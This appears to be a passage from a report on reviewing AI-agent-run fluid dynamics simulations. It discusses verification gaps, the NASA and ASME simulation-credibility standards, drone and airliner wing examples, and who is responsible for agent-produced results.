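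Twelve people are too few to rule out a real improvement, and reviewing a simulation is a different task from theirs. It is harder in some ways, because the participants could repeat the search in a browser, whereas a reviewer can't repeat a long simulation in five minutes. But a CFD engineer knows enough to spot some errors easily, and would probably question a k–ε result near stall on seeing which model was used. A non-expert reviewer lacks that knowledge and can't quickly repeat the simulation either.

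Reviewers also need records of what an agent did. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, surveyed 24 systems that automate parts of research, mostly in machine learning. The developers of 83 per cent had released the code, but only 38 per cent had released the random seeds or step-by-step records needed to reproduce a run. Nine of the systems could run a full cycle of proposing, testing and revising on their own. Only one of the nine had a check inside the cycle with outside validation, and that system, which searches for new materials, predates language-model agents. Ding and colleagues call this the verification gap. Simulation agents' work is somewhat easier to check, because the case and the solver's log are ordinary files that an engineer can open.

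Lotz and Wenzel (2026), in *Research with AI Agents*, note that the records of complex agents are usually too long for people to review, and that a model's account of its reasoning doesn't reliably describe how it reached an answer. They also cite the well-documented tendency of people to confirm an automated system's decisions. A reviewer will do better with a short list of the choices that affect the result, in which a program has marked the ones nobody has checked, than with the full record.

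A reviewer can close much of the gap, but mainly if the reviewer is an expert. One expert can still support many more simulations than without agents, provided that the later ones stay close to those the expert reviewed. In the injector study, an engineer reviewed three shapes and the agent then ran 137 more.

### How much evidence a decision needs

A result needs more evidence when more depends on it, and engineering standards include procedures for deciding how much. NASA published its standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, in 2008. It followed the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Engineers had assessed the damage to Columbia's wing with a program developed from much smaller impacts. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, its standard for simulations of medical devices, in 2018.

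Under V&V 40, a team starts by writing down the question it has to answer and what the simulation will contribute, which the standard calls the context of use. It then rates the risk of relying on the model from the consequence of a wrong decision and the model's influence, meaning how much weight the simulation carries beside other evidence such as tests. A team can therefore reduce the risk by adding a physical test, without improving the simulation. The higher the risk, the stricter the goals the team sets for verification and validation.

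NASA's standard also considers influence and consequence. Its 2008 version rates a result from 0 to 4 on eight factors, including verification, validation, the quality of the input data and the qualifications of the people involved. A run by a non-expert whose agent chose everything would presumably get a low rating for qualifications, however good the mesh. The result could still be used, but the person making the decision could see from the rating where the evidence is weak.

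Suppose a small company wants to choose a wing section for a drone. An agent simulates 40 candidates at a 4-degree angle of attack, and the company will test the best three in a wind tunnel. The simulations determine which three are tested, but the company will make its final choice from the tunnel results. A mistake would mean a few weeks' delay or a slightly less efficient drone. At 4 degrees the flow should stay mostly attached, which the usual turbulence models handle fairly well. Only the ranking matters, so an error that shifts every candidate's result by the same amount won't affect the choice.

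A non-expert could reasonably rely on an agent here, with some precautions. The company should use one script for all 40 sections to keep the conditions the same. If the agent set up each case afresh and went wrong as often as PhyNiKCE did, it would simulate the wrong problem in six or seven of the 40 cases. Wind-tunnel tests would reveal a poor section among the final three, but not a good one that the agent had wrongly discarded, because nobody would test it.

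Now suppose the company builds a passenger aircraft and wants to use a simulation to certify that the wing keeps enough lift near 15 degrees. If there is no test, the simulation has great influence on the decision, and an error could kill people. A turbulence model that keeps the flow attached too long would typically overestimate the lift just where the pilot most needs a margin. For the five premises, the standards' approach would call for roughly the following evidence.

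| Premise | Screening 40 wing sections | Certifying lift near stall |
|---|---|---|
| The solver is sound | A widely used solver and version | Recorded tests of that exact version and of every analysis script |
| The case matches the request | The user reads a list of the conditions | An independent engineer compares the files with the requirement |
| The numerical error is small enough | A mesh study on a few of the sections | A mesh study and an averaging error for each reported condition |
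| The physical model is suitable | One section with published measurements, as a control | Measurements on a similar wing at similar angles and Reynolds numbers |
| Open points are in the report | A program lists failed and missing checks | The same list, with a named engineer's decision on each item |

An agent could produce most of the middle column today. An agent and a non-expert could not produce the right-hand column on their own, mainly because it requires measurements and engineers' decisions. Aviation rules generally require a manufacturer to demonstrate stall in flight anyway, so the simulation has less influence and needs less evidence to support it.

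### Who answers for the result

Lotz and Wenzel, writing for pathology researchers, argue that an AI system can't bear responsibility, so legal and moral responsibility stays with people. They add that only someone able to check a result can take responsibility for it. A non-expert company owner who signs off a simulated stall speed is legally responsible, but the signature isn't evidence that the speed is right if the owner couldn't have recognised a wrong one.

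Laboratory staff can use an analyser without rechecking it each time because someone with expertise has already validated it once against reference samples. This works if the task is fixed and the reference samples represent it. An agent that gets a different task every time doesn't meet those conditions. Developers can still validate individual tools, such as a meshing script or a drag calculation, but the agent's choices of tools and inputs remain unvalidated.

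CFD Forge's contracts and the reviewed injector procedure both resemble the analyser more than an unconstrained agent does. Responsibility for such simulations divides fairly naturally. The engineers who approved the procedure are responsible for the physical model, the mesh and the limits. The user is responsible for describing the problem honestly and staying within the approved range, much of which a program can enforce. A user who goes outside that range is responsible for choices that nobody has checked. That risk may be acceptable for the drone company, because wind tunnel tests come next. For the passenger aircraft, a qualified engineer has to approve the turbulence model, even if an agent chose it.
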